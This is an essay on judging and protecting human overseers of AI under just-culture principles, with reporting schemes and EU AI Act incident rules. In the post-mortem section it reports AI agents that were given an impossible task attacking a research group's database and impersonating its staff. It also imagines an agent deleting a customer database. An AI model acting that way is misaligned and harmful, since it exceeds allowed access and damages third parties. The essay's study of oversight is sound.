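An overseer who approves a convincing but wrong output, overrides a correct one or misses an alert among hundreds of false ones has usually made an honest error. Approving files in seconds and switching off a warning are harder to judge, because much depends on what the employer demanded. Recording a review that never took place should normally not be protected. These judgments rest on analogy, since Reason, Marx and NHS England designed their tests for people such as pilots and nurses.

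### Accepting a plausible wrong output

Suppose the caseworker looked at the payslip, thought the AI's income figure was right and approved the file. They intended no harm and broke no rule, so the result under Reason's decision tree depends mainly on the substitution test. Several experiments show how often trained people make the same mistake.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with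 error-free advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

Experience helps, but not enough. In the older mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave people a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

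| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI misled them, so a radiologist from any of the three groups would pass Johnston's version of the substitution test. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to everyday practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

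The result of Johnston's test can also depend on what the AI showed the physician. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Someone who abandoned the right answer would therefore fail Johnston's test, since most colleagues kept it. But when physicians thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, they abandoned the right one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support, so a physician misled by a convincing citation would pass.

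The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an assessor should look at the screen as the overseer saw it. The physician would be excused either way under Reason's more lenient version of the test.

People also let through errors that look obvious afterwards. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. When four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks were off by an average of about 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed the 5. The average error was 22% larger if they thought an AI had. When the proposed mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether they thought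 it came from a colleague or an AI. The teachers were answering a survey that affected no real student, and they might have taken more care with their own class. But the result is a reason to be cautious about calling a missed error reckless because it seems obvious.

Other figures are much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. That percentage includes observations where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often pathologists resisted wrong advice. But it suggests that a good system may rarely mislead people, even if they are vulnerable when it does.

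Accepting a plausible wrong output should therefore count as an honest error unless the overseer skipped a check they knew was required and had time to make. If the caseworker never opened the payslip, Marx would probably call that at-risk behaviour.

It would be unfair to treat an overseer who chose the wrong check like one who didn't look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw an AI agent. They ran tests and inspected its work, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Someone who makes this mistake needs a better procedure or more training.

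Overseers deserve particular leniency when they miss something an AI left out. If an AI-written medical note omits a patient's allergy, nothing on the page looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that an AI checker could pick the faulty note from a pair about 89% of the time when the error was something in the note, but did little better than chance when something was missing. Results improved when the researchers had an AI first list the facts from the consultation and then check each one against the note. A hospital could give its doctors a similar list, and a doctor who ignored it would have less of an excuse.

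### Overriding a correct output

Suppose the AI correctly recommends ending a payment, but the caseworker distrusts it and keeps the payment going. The caseworker meant to override the system but didn't mean to cause an overpayment. They broke no rule, because under the AI Act overseers are supposed to be able to disregard an output. Whether this counts as an honest error again depends on the substitution test.

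Experts often make this mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate, and that this tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. An average can hide the fact that people both trust AI too much and ignore it too often. For example, a radiologist might accept a wrong suggestion on one scan and reject a correct one on the next.

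A wrong override is therefore normally an honest error too. The overseer's reason matters most. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked, but that the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. A caseworker who overrode the system because the claimant had phoned about a new job had a sensible reason, even if it turned out to be mistaken. It would be much harder to defend a caseworker who, without reading the files, routinely overrode recommendations against people they liked.

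Employers could easily treat a wrong override more harshly than a wrong approval, since an override leaves a trace and people judge wrong overrides more severely. Suppose a caseworker doubts ten recommendations, six of which are wrong. If they override all ten, they prevent six wrong decisions and make four mistakes that anyone can find in the log. If they approve all ten, they let six wrong decisions through and the log looks normal. An employer who disciplines people only for wrong overrides would punish the caseworker for the four mistakes but not for the six, and other caseworkers would learn to approve recommendations they doubt.

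The employer could avoid this by auditing approvals and overrides at the same rate and applying the same test to both. Some caseworkers might then override the AI too often. That does harm when the AI is good, but coaching can deal with it without making them afraid to disagree.

### Missing an alert among many false ones

Suppose a bank analyst receives 200 fraud alerts a day from an AI system. About four are real, and the analyst closes one of those after a quick look. The analyst did not mean to let the fraud through, and the main question is how well anyone could do this job.

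People find it difficult to spot rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they had practised and knew the proportion in advance. People lean towards answering "no" when something is rare, and researchers have seen the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. A trained analyst might do better than the students, but real alerts are rarer in this bank than cancerous cells were in the experiment.

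The bank can't necessarily solve the problem by adding people, because a majority vote will usually miss what most people miss. When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the group missed more of the rare cells than the average student did.

Under Reason's tree, the missed alert would probably count as a blameless or system-induced error. Clearing alerts without opening them would instead be at-risk behaviour if the analyst believed the alerts were worthless. It would be reckless to open the alert, recognise likely fraud and close it anyway to get home on time.

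### Approving in seconds to meet a quota

Suppose the benefits office requires each caseworker to process 600 AI recommendations in a seven-hour day, which leaves 42 seconds for each. Under the written procedure, they must compare the AI's figures with the payslips, which takes about three minutes per recommendation. Nobody could do that for more than about 140 of the 600.

A caseworker who approves files in seconds is knowingly breaking this procedure. Under Reason's tree, this is a system-induced violation because the procedure was unworkable. The older NHS guide would lead to a similar answer, because a rule that nobody can follow is not in routine use. Under Marx's approach, a manager would have to find out what made the shortcut attractive, and in this office the cause would be easy to find.

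Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The experiment didn't include a quota, but one would probably make this worse, since every correction takes time that the caseworker doesn't have.

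The verdict would be less favourable if the caseworker had time to spare, for example because they approved everything by noon and went home, or if colleagues with the same quota had found a way to read the riskiest files properly.

In this office, every caseworker passes the substitution test because they all rubber-stamp, so a practice that harms claimants starts to look acceptable. The test judges the individual caseworker correctly, but the assessor then needs to ask the same questions about whoever set the quota. A manager who had never timed a review might have made an honest error, but one who kept the quota after reading three complaints that it was impossible would be much closer to recklessness than any of the caseworkers.

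### Switching off a warning

A person supervising software agents gets a prompt whenever an agent is about to delete something. The prompt appears 60 times a day, almost always for temporary files, so the supervisor turns it off. A week later an agent deletes a customer database.

Unlike missing an alert, turning off the prompt was a deliberate choice, and it removed a safeguard for every later decision. If a workable company rule required the prompt to stay on, then under Reason's tree this may have been a reckless violation. If the settings menu offered the option and no rule mentioned it, there was no violation, and the assessor would move on to the substitution test. Marx would ask whether the supervisor saw the danger. A supervisor who thought the prompts only concerned temporary files has taken a shortcut and needs coaching.

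The most important fact is what the supervisor knew about the warning's value. If the warning had stopped a serious deletion the previous week, the supervisor could hardly claim not to know what it was for. Turning off warnings only for temporary files would have solved most of the problem, so a supervisor who could have done this but turned off all of them also has a weaker case. But if the supervisor had asked for such a filter twice and nobody had answered, the company would share much of the responsibility.

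Organisations also switch off safeguards, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking before the crash in Tempe. Whoever makes that decision should face the same questions as the overseer.

### Recording a review that never took place

In the clearest of the six cases, a caseworker ticks a box marked "I have compared the AI's figures with the payslips" on forty files without opening any of them, knowing the statement is false. An impossible quota can explain why they didn't read the files, but not why they lied about it, since telling the truth takes no extra time.

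Under Reason's tree, this would be a possible reckless violation, and under Regulation 376/2014 a comparable act in aviation would probably count as wilful misconduct. A false record also deprives the organisation of the information that just culture is meant to produce. An auditor who believes someone compared the figures may look for the cause of an error in the wrong place, and a claimant who appeals may have to argue against a check that never happened.

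The software can change this verdict. Suppose the program has a single button labelled "Reviewed and approved" and won't close the file until the caseworker clicks it. A hurried caseworker can't approve a file without claiming to have reviewed it, and an employer who built that button shouldn't call every quick click a lie. This would be closer to the quota case. The office could separate approval from the claim of review by adding an option such as "approved without full review", which would also show managers how often files are approved that way. If a manager told caseworkers to tick the box regardless, much of the blame would shift to the manager, though probably not all of it.

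### How many misses are normal?

A single missed error is weak evidence about an overseer's ability, as an invented example shows. A reviewer sees 300 outputs a day, of which an average of six (2%) are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong outputs and so misses an average of 1.2 a day.

The chance that any particular output is both wrong and missed is 2% of 20%, or 0.4%. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 300 outputs without a miss is 0.996^300, or about 30%. The reviewer will miss at least one error on about 70% of days, and three or more on about one day in eight. Over a year of 220 working days, they will miss roughly 264 errors.

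Given the experiments, the real catch rate may be lower than 80%. A reviewer who caught only half of the wrong outputs would miss three a day on average and at least one on about 95% of days.

Reason's last question, whether the person has a history of unsafe acts, doesn't work well here. It makes sense for a pilot who rarely makes a serious mistake, but every reviewer in this example would build up a history within a week. An assessor would learn more from comparing the reviewer's miss rate with that of colleagues who review similar files.

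Real errors also tend to cluster. If a software update makes the system misread every back payment, a reviewer who doesn't know about the flaw may miss fifteen errors in one morning. It would be unfair to count these as fifteen separate failures, because they all come from the same misunderstanding.

### What planted errors can show

An office can't calculate a miss rate from reports alone, but it could plant known errors among the real files and count how many each reviewer catches.

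Suppose the office plants 20 errors for each of its 50 reviewers, all of whom catch 80% in the long run. They will catch 16 on average, but each has about a 3% chance of catching 12 or fewer through bad luck alone, so one or two of the 50 will probably look much worse than they are. If the office disciplined anyone who caught 12 or fewer, it would have about an 80% chance of punishing at least one reviewer for bad luck.

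The test is still useful for finding people who need help. If five of the 50 reviewers really catch only 60%, about three of them would score 12 or lower, along with one or two of the 45 typical reviewers. The office could test the low scorers again, because a typical reviewer has only about a one in a thousand chance of scoring that badly twice.

Planting all 20 errors on one day would distort the result. It would raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to more than 8%, and people find more errors when errors are common. Reviewers might do well on the test and then miss errors again the next day. Planting one error each working day for four weeks would give a more realistic score.

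Planted items can also train people. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling platform. About a third of the images were test items with immediate feedback, and the rest were ordinary work, in which 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test items from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in their ordinary work but raised more false alarms. For an AI overseer, a false alarm could mean overriding a correct output. An employer who used this method and then punished wrong overrides would be punishing errors that the training had made more likely.

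### Compared with whom?

The European aviation regulation sets its standard by a person's "experience and training". That works fairly well for pilots, who hold licences and train for specific aircraft. A radiologist who checks an AI's suggestions at least belongs to a profession with standards for reading scans. But overseeing AI is rarely a profession in its own right, and we can't infer from a caseworker's knowledge of benefits law how well they should be able to spot a language model's mistakes.

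Even in specialist fields, it is unclear how familiar someone must be with language models to oversee one. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that use publicly available information, lists this as an open question. It also describes human oversight as the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of using AI responsibly in those investigations.

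The law recently became less demanding about this. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation from July 2026, now requires them only to "take measures to support the development" of it, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators explained that strict obligations would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular.

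Employers who use high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to competent, trained people once Article 26(2) applies. For other systems, a short online course might be enough to comply with Article 4. An employer that chooses the short course should expect less of its overseers, since Reason treats deficient training as a failing of the system. The amendment also provides for the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member states' representatives, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy, which assessors could eventually compare people against.

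Even brief instruction can make some difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of participants who had been warned of this risk later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than catching a particular one, so a warning alone wouldn't justify holding someone to a high standard.

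Without a professional standard, an assessor may ask colleagues whether they would have caught the mistake, but they may not know. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. The choice of colleagues also matters, because Beck et al. found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. A panel of sceptics might believe that anyone would have spotted the misread payslip.

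The office could test this instead of asking, by putting the same file, with the same wrong recommendation, into ten colleagues' normal workload without telling them. An aviation investigator can't easily recreate a misheard clearance for ten other crews. If seven of the colleagues approve the recommendation, the caseworker passes the substitution test, and the office has good reason to reopen its other files with back payments.

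## How would an error-reporting scheme for AI overseers work?

An overseer who noticed an error would send a short report to a small team outside their line of management. The team would keep the overseer's name confidential and look for causes in the software and the working conditions. It would report faults in the AI to the supplier and tell the overseer what had changed. Some American hospitals already collect reports of AI errors, and researchers have proposed other parts of such a scheme, but how the parts should fit together is still disputed.

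### AI errors in hospital reporting systems

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms. It is adding a flag to its patient-safety reporting system so that staff can mark events involving AI, and it has opened an inbox for AI problems that don't affect safety. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports. They work with the people responsible for the tool but reach their own conclusions. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes this scheme and a similar channel at MedStar Health, another hospital system, but doesn't give the number of AI events either has recorded.

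Raj Ratwani, who leads MedStar's research on human factors, called its reporting channel "a weak solution". A nurse may report that a medical note left out an allergy without realising that AI wrote the note. Staff may also miss the error. Ratwani described simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, and 75% of them missed an error in the draft. MedStar therefore also plans to test its AI tools regularly. Because people can only report errors they notice, any reporting scheme needs such tests too.

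People do notice things that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

In September 2025, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, announced guidance it had written with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals (CHAI, 2025). The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, advises hospitals to treat AI near misses, such as an unsafe recommendation, like other patient-safety events, recording them in their existing incident systems and, where appropriate, sending de-identified details to a patient safety organisation. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification in responsible AI use, according to 24x7, a healthcare technology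 magazine.

The "blinded" reporting in the guidance protects the patient's privacy and the hospital's identity. The guidance doesn't address how a hospital should treat the person who reports, so a hospital could follow it fully and still discipline a doctor who admitted to signing a faulty AI note.

### Following the AI or overruling it

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) describes a "double bind" for pilots who work with AI. After an accident, it is as easy to blame a pilot for ignoring an AI's advice as for following advice that turned out to be unsafe. Kirwan warned that staff who worry about this may agree with the AI whenever a situation is unclear, and may say less about their reasoning afterwards. A pilot who wrote that they had considered the AI's advice but trusted their own experience could have trouble explaining that sentence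 in court.

This is a problem for a reporting scheme because the overseer's reasoning is often the most useful part of a report. If a caseworker reports overriding a recommendation because the AI had confused two members of a family, an analyst knows what fault to look for, whereas a report containing only "I disagreed" is almost useless.

Franchina (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, raises the same two situations for air traffic controllers and asks whether the AI's suggestion becomes the standard for judging what the controller did. A reporting scheme should instead judge an override by the facts of the case, since differing from the AI's recommendation doesn't show that the controller was wrong. Franchina would keep the just culture principle as it is but treat the AI as a participant in the event, so an investigator would have to examine its mistakes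 as well as the controller's.

Kirwan pointed out that investigators might need expertise in data science, and that even then they may not be able to establish why an advanced AI gave particular advice. But a reporting scheme can often work without a full explanation. If the AI makes the same mistake on ten similar files, the office knows enough to stop relying on it for files of that kind.

### Blameless reviews of software failures

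Software companies often hold a "blameless post-mortem" after a failure, in which the people involved write down what happened and what allowed it to happen, without looking for a culprit.

In October 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. They also tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how both organisations published accounts of the episode. In its account, Trajectory reported a gap in oversight that arose when a manager went on medical leave.

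Asking why nobody was covering for the manager is more useful than asking who was to blame for not watching the agents, because the next absence could cause the same problem.

But people usually hold a post-mortem when they already know something has gone wrong. Neely also thought that each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish. A caseworker who privately discovers a wrong approval is under no such pressure, so the benefits office needs a way to hear about failures that only one person has noticed.

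### What the published proposals leave open

Sidhu and colleagues found that AI, unlike other high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses. Several researchers have proposed parts of one.

Dobbe's argument for just culture in AI takes three steps from Dekker's work. An organisation should first design a process for dealing with harmful events and risky acts. The process should not interfere with performance reviews, and should make clear how people reach their judgements and allow appeals. The organisation should then choose impartial people who understand the work to take part. It should also decide who chooses them, so that managers can't impose the process on everyone else. These steps would make the judging fairer, but they don't specify what an overseer should report or what should happen to the report.

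Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want organisations to make it easy to report near misses, offer "protected escalation pathways", and use reports to improve tests, interfaces and policies. They also argue that reviewers need organisational protection to exercise independent judgement. But they don't say who should receive the reports or what the reporter would be protected from.

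Sidhu and colleagues go further and provide a form for reporting incidents to an outside body. The form sensibly separates what the system did from what may have caused it, and lets reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown. However, it asks for the reporter's full name without any promise about how the receiving body will use it. It also asks who was affected and how, which is hard to answer after a near miss.

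Gleb Tsipursky argued in Independent Australia's *AI near misses* for enough openness to show "what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked". A job title would be enough to show who noticed, whereas publishing the name could discourage the next person from reporting an error.

Governments have concentrated on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put an official in charge of designing the process. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that such incidents are reported or independently investigated. Better rules for developers would help governments learn what a model did, but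 an overseer's report may also reveal what a person failed to catch, so it needs protections that a company's disclosure doesn't.

### What overseers should report

The benefits office could ask its caseworkers to report:

- wrong AI outputs that they caught before approving them, known as good catches;
- wrong outputs that they approved and later recognised;
- correct outputs that they overrode by mistake;
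- conditions that make errors likely, such as a confusing screen or an impossible quota;
- sudden changes in the AI's behaviour, for example after an update.

Good catches are the easiest reports to start with, because the reporter has nothing to confess. They are also valuable because when one caseworker catches a misread payslip, colleagues have probably approved others like it. The scheme should also cover wrong overrides. Otherwise the office would hear only about the AI's mistakes and might overestimate how often caseworkers should overrule it.

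Overseers don't have time to report every small correction, so a reasonable rule would be to report an error if it could have changed a decision and a colleague might miss it.

Reporting should probably be voluntary. Denmark paired its duty to report with immunity from state penalties, but an employer can only promise not to impose penalties of its own. A duty to report would also be hard to enforce, because the employer can't easily tell whether a caseworker hid an error or never noticed it.

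### A short form

In interviews, 15 laboratory workers named complicated paperwork, as well as blame, as a reason for not reporting incidents (Vijayan, 2025, *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*). The form should therefore take only a few minutes, and the office's software should fill in technical details that a caseworker may not know.

Suppose a caseworker spots a misread back payment just before approving the file. The completed form might look like this:

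| Field | The caseworker's report |
|---|---|
| **File and model version** (filled in automatically) | File 20418, version 4.2 |
| **What did the AI recommend?** | Stop housing support, because monthly income is €2,600 |
| **What do you think is correct?** | Continue support; €1,100 is back pay, so regular income is €1,500 |
| **What did you do?** | Rejected the recommendation |
| **Did the error take effect?** (yes, no, don't know) | No |
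| **What helped you notice?** | The claimant had mentioned back pay on the phone, so I opened the payslip |
| **What made the error easy to miss?** | The main screen shows only total income, and we have 42 seconds per file |
| **Could it affect other files?** | Probably; I hadn't seen it before Monday's update |
| **How can we contact you?** (stored separately) | Name and phone number |

On the form, the caseworker describes what made the error easy to miss, not why they missed it or nearly did. This focuses the report on things the office can change and doesn't invite a confession. If the analysts need more detail about the caseworker's reasoning, they can phone and write down only what helps to explain the fault. That would ease, but not remove, Kirwan's worry about candid reports.

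### Who receives the report

The report should not go to the caseworker's line manager, who writes their appraisal and may have set the quota that caused the problem. Even a fair-minded manager who learns that a caseworker approved forty files without reading them may find it hard to forget this when considering them for promotion. One laboratory supervisor told Vijayan that staff in other units still saw reporting as negative, because it might affect their performance evaluation.

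The office could instead appoint a team of two or three people, including an experienced caseworker and somebody who understands the AI. Managers and staff representatives would choose them together, following Dobbe's steps. The team would answer to the head of the office, and written rules would let it reveal a name only in certain cases, such as when a caseworker had knowingly recorded reviews that never took place.

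An outside body with no power over the people who report to it, like NASA in the American scheme for pilots, would be easier to trust. But an internal team can open the files and get a decision corrected the same day, which matters because confidentiality must not leave a family without money it is owed. The office can tell the family about its mistake and correct it without naming the caseworker.

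### From near miss to fix

The report about file 20418 arrives on Thursday afternoon. The team checks whether the error is harming anyone now, whether other files could contain it, and whether the law requires the office to notify an authority. This near miss harmed nobody, but other families may already be losing support, so the team treats the report as urgent.

On Friday, the team searches the files that caseworkers have processed since Monday's update. In 90 of them, the AI counted back pay as regular income. Caseworkers caught the error in 20 files and approved the other 70. Of the 20 good catches, only one led to a report. The team sends the 70 decisions for correction, and the head of the office pauses AI recommendations for any file with back pay.

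The team then looks for causes in three places:

- **The model version.** The team runs ten of the affected files through the previous version, which reads all of them correctly. The update is therefore the likely cause.
- **The interface.** The main screen shows one figure for income, and caseworkers need two more clicks to open the payslip.
- **The workload.** Caseworkers typically spent 40 seconds on the files they approved and three minutes on those they corrected. Part of the difference is the time it takes to make a correction, but 40 seconds is too short to compare the figures properly.

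The office can display the payslip next to the AI's figure and allow more time for files with irregular income. If the team had examined only the model, the office could have done little except wait for the supplier.

Within a week, the team tells the caseworker what it found and what will change. The other caseworkers get a short notice about back payments that doesn't name the person who reported the problem. The notice should explain the fault, not just add a rule. One laboratory worker complained to Vijayan that a report led only to an email with new rules, when it should have led people to ask why the incident happened.

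The team also sends the supplier the version number and the ten test files, without the names of claimants or caseworkers. The supplier finds the fault and corrects it three weeks later. Before turning the recommendations back on, the office runs the corrected version on all 90 files, since a fix that works on ten examples may fail on others. Then the team tells the caseworker that the problem has been solved.

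### One fault, thousands of reports

A misheard clearance usually affects one flight, but a faulty update can cause the same error in every office that installs it. If caseworkers across the country sent 2,000 reports about back payments, a team that investigated each one would have little time for anything else. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

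The team could open a single record for each fault and keep separate counts of the affected files (90 in the example), the good catches (20) and the reports (1). These counts show that caseworkers caught only 22% of the errors, so human review was a poor safeguard against this fault. They also show that 19 of the 20 good catches went unreported, so the office can't assume that a fault with few reports is rare. Recording the fault only as one incident, or only as 90, would hide both the catch rate and the reporting rate.

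Caseworkers should still be able to add their own report to an existing record with a click. If protection depends on reporting, nobody should lose it because a colleague reported the same fault first.

### When only the supplier can fix it

Real suppliers may be less helpful than the one in the example. At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani said that suppliers of electronic health records typically have "hold-harmless" clauses in their contracts, which leave the liability with the hospital. He saw something similar happening with AI and wanted suppliers to share responsibility. The benefits office will be in a stronger position if its contract requires the supplier to answer fault reports by a deadline, give notice of updates, and let the office test files on the previous version.

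The office should send the supplier evidence of the fault but not the caseworker's account of missing it. Kirwan expected that after an accident an AI developer might claim that the human remained in charge. A caseworker's admission that they never opened the payslip would support that claim, and the supplier doesn't need the admission to correct the software.

The supplier may also have built its product on another company's model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls for a way to send risk information to everyone in the supply chain who may need to act on it, and suggests that reports of harmful events could be sent the same way. An office that downloads a free model and runs it itself may have no supplier to contact. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting that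 takes account of such open models. Until such reporting exists, the office may have to check the affected files by hand or switch to another model.

### Logs can identify the reporter

Removing a caseworker's name from a report does little to hide them from their employer, because the office's system records who approved or rejected each file and when. If an anonymous report mentions a housing file wrongly approved on Thursday afternoon, a manager with access to the log could probably identify the caseworker within minutes. Deleting the file number won't help if only one file fits the description.

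Sidhu and colleagues recommend checking whether anyone could re-identify people by comparing different logs. They are mainly concerned with outsiders who get hold of users' data. An employer could re-identify people much more easily because it already owns the logs.

The office should therefore promise confidentiality rather than anonymity, because it has some chance of delivering confidentiality. Only the reporting team would see the file number, and anything it published would give just the month and the type of fault. The system should also record every search of the logs, so the team can tell if a manager has tried to identify a reporter. Staff will trust the scheme more if searching the logs for that purpose is a disciplinary offence.

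Logs would also undermine a rule like the one in European aviation, which bars state proceedings only if the report is the authorities' sole source. The benefits office could nearly always claim another source, because its own log records every wrong approval. The American waiver, which has no such condition, is a better model. The office could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest error within ten days of noticing it, even if an audit also finds it.

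### Logs can become surveillance

The team could discover that caseworkers had too little time only because it knew how long they spent on each file. A manager could use the same figures to rank the caseworkers. Caseworkers who expected this might leave a file open while they made coffee, to appear to have read it carefully. They might also avoid overriding the AI to keep their override rate close to the average. The logs would then be a less accurate record of how caseworkers work.

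One of Vijayan's interviewees described checking CCTV footage to find out who was using laboratory equipment when it broke, because students did not always report breakages. This may identify the right student, but it also teaches the others that the laboratory tries to trace breakages to a person.

The office could give managers figures for whole teams and let only the reporting team see individual records. It should still allow those records to be used in some disciplinary cases, because claimants deserve an investigation if someone has knowingly falsified reviews. But a manager should need specific grounds to search them, and permission from somebody outside the caseworker's line of management. An error report alone should never be enough to justify a search.

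### Small offices need a shared receiver

A town office with three caseworkers can't hide which of them sent a report. It also handles too few files to recognise a pattern. Suppose a fault affects one file in 2,000, and caseworkers catch and report it one time in five. An office with 1,000 files a year would receive one report of it per decade on average. Fifty such offices together would receive about five reports a year.

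If all fifty used the same receiving body, it could protect reporters better and notice the fault sooner. An association of towns could run it, provided it had no power to punish caseworkers or their employers. There are precedents in European aviation and in American patient safety organisations. The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend sending blinded reports of AI events to an independent organisation that can share the lessons.

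When the shared body learned of a fault, it could warn all fifty offices at once without revealing which one had reported it. Each office would need someone with authority to act on the warning, because an outside body can't pause the AI or reopen a decision.

Sometimes a caseworker can't wait for a warning to come back. If a family is about to lose its housing support because of an approval the caseworker gave last week, the caseworker has to tell somebody in the office today. In a town with three caseworkers, everyone will know whose mistake it was. Confidentiality can't protect the caseworker at that point, so they have to rely on the employer's promise not to punish an honest error.

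## Does the AI Act's serious-incident reporting protect overseers?

The AI Act's reporting rules do not protect overseers. Companies must tell the authorities when a high-risk AI system has contributed to death or other serious harm, but the rules do not limit what an employer may do to the person who let the error through. The rules also leave out near misses, and for now they may not apply to any system. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, but an overseer's honest mistake may not involve a breach.

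### From the dispatcher to the authority

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The system ranks a man with chest pain as non-urgent, the dispatcher accepts the ranking, and the man dies before an ambulance arrives. The next morning the dispatcher listens to the call again and realises the ranking was wrong. Once all the Act's rules apply, the news should pass from the dispatcher to the ambulance service, then to the provider, and then to the authority.

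At the first step, the Act neither requires the dispatcher to speak up nor protects them if they do. The later steps depend on this one, because Article 26(5) obliges the service to report an incident only when it has identified one. If the dispatcher keeps quiet and nobody else replays the call, no reporting deadline starts.

Once the service knows about a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the service takes over the provider's duties.

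The provider must then report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it has to do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, a suspicion is enough. There is also a final deadline, which depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm listed in Article 3(49) | Provider's deadline after learning of it | How the Commission's draft interprets it |
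|---|---|---|
| **Death** | 10 days | Includes deaths that the AI caused indirectly |
| **Serious harm to health** | 15 days | For example, a stay in hospital or a serious psychological illness |
| **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days | For example, losing patient records that nobody can restore |
| **Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights** | 15 days | Only significant interference with these rights on a large scale |
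| **Serious harm to property or the environment** | 15 days | For example, damage that makes property unusable for its purpose |

The two-day limit also applies to any serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

If the ambulance service told the provider about the death on a Tuesday, the provider would have until Friday of the following week to report it. It could send an incomplete report and fill in the details later. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must also notify the European Commission. In Germany, that authority is the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, which took on this role on 29 July.

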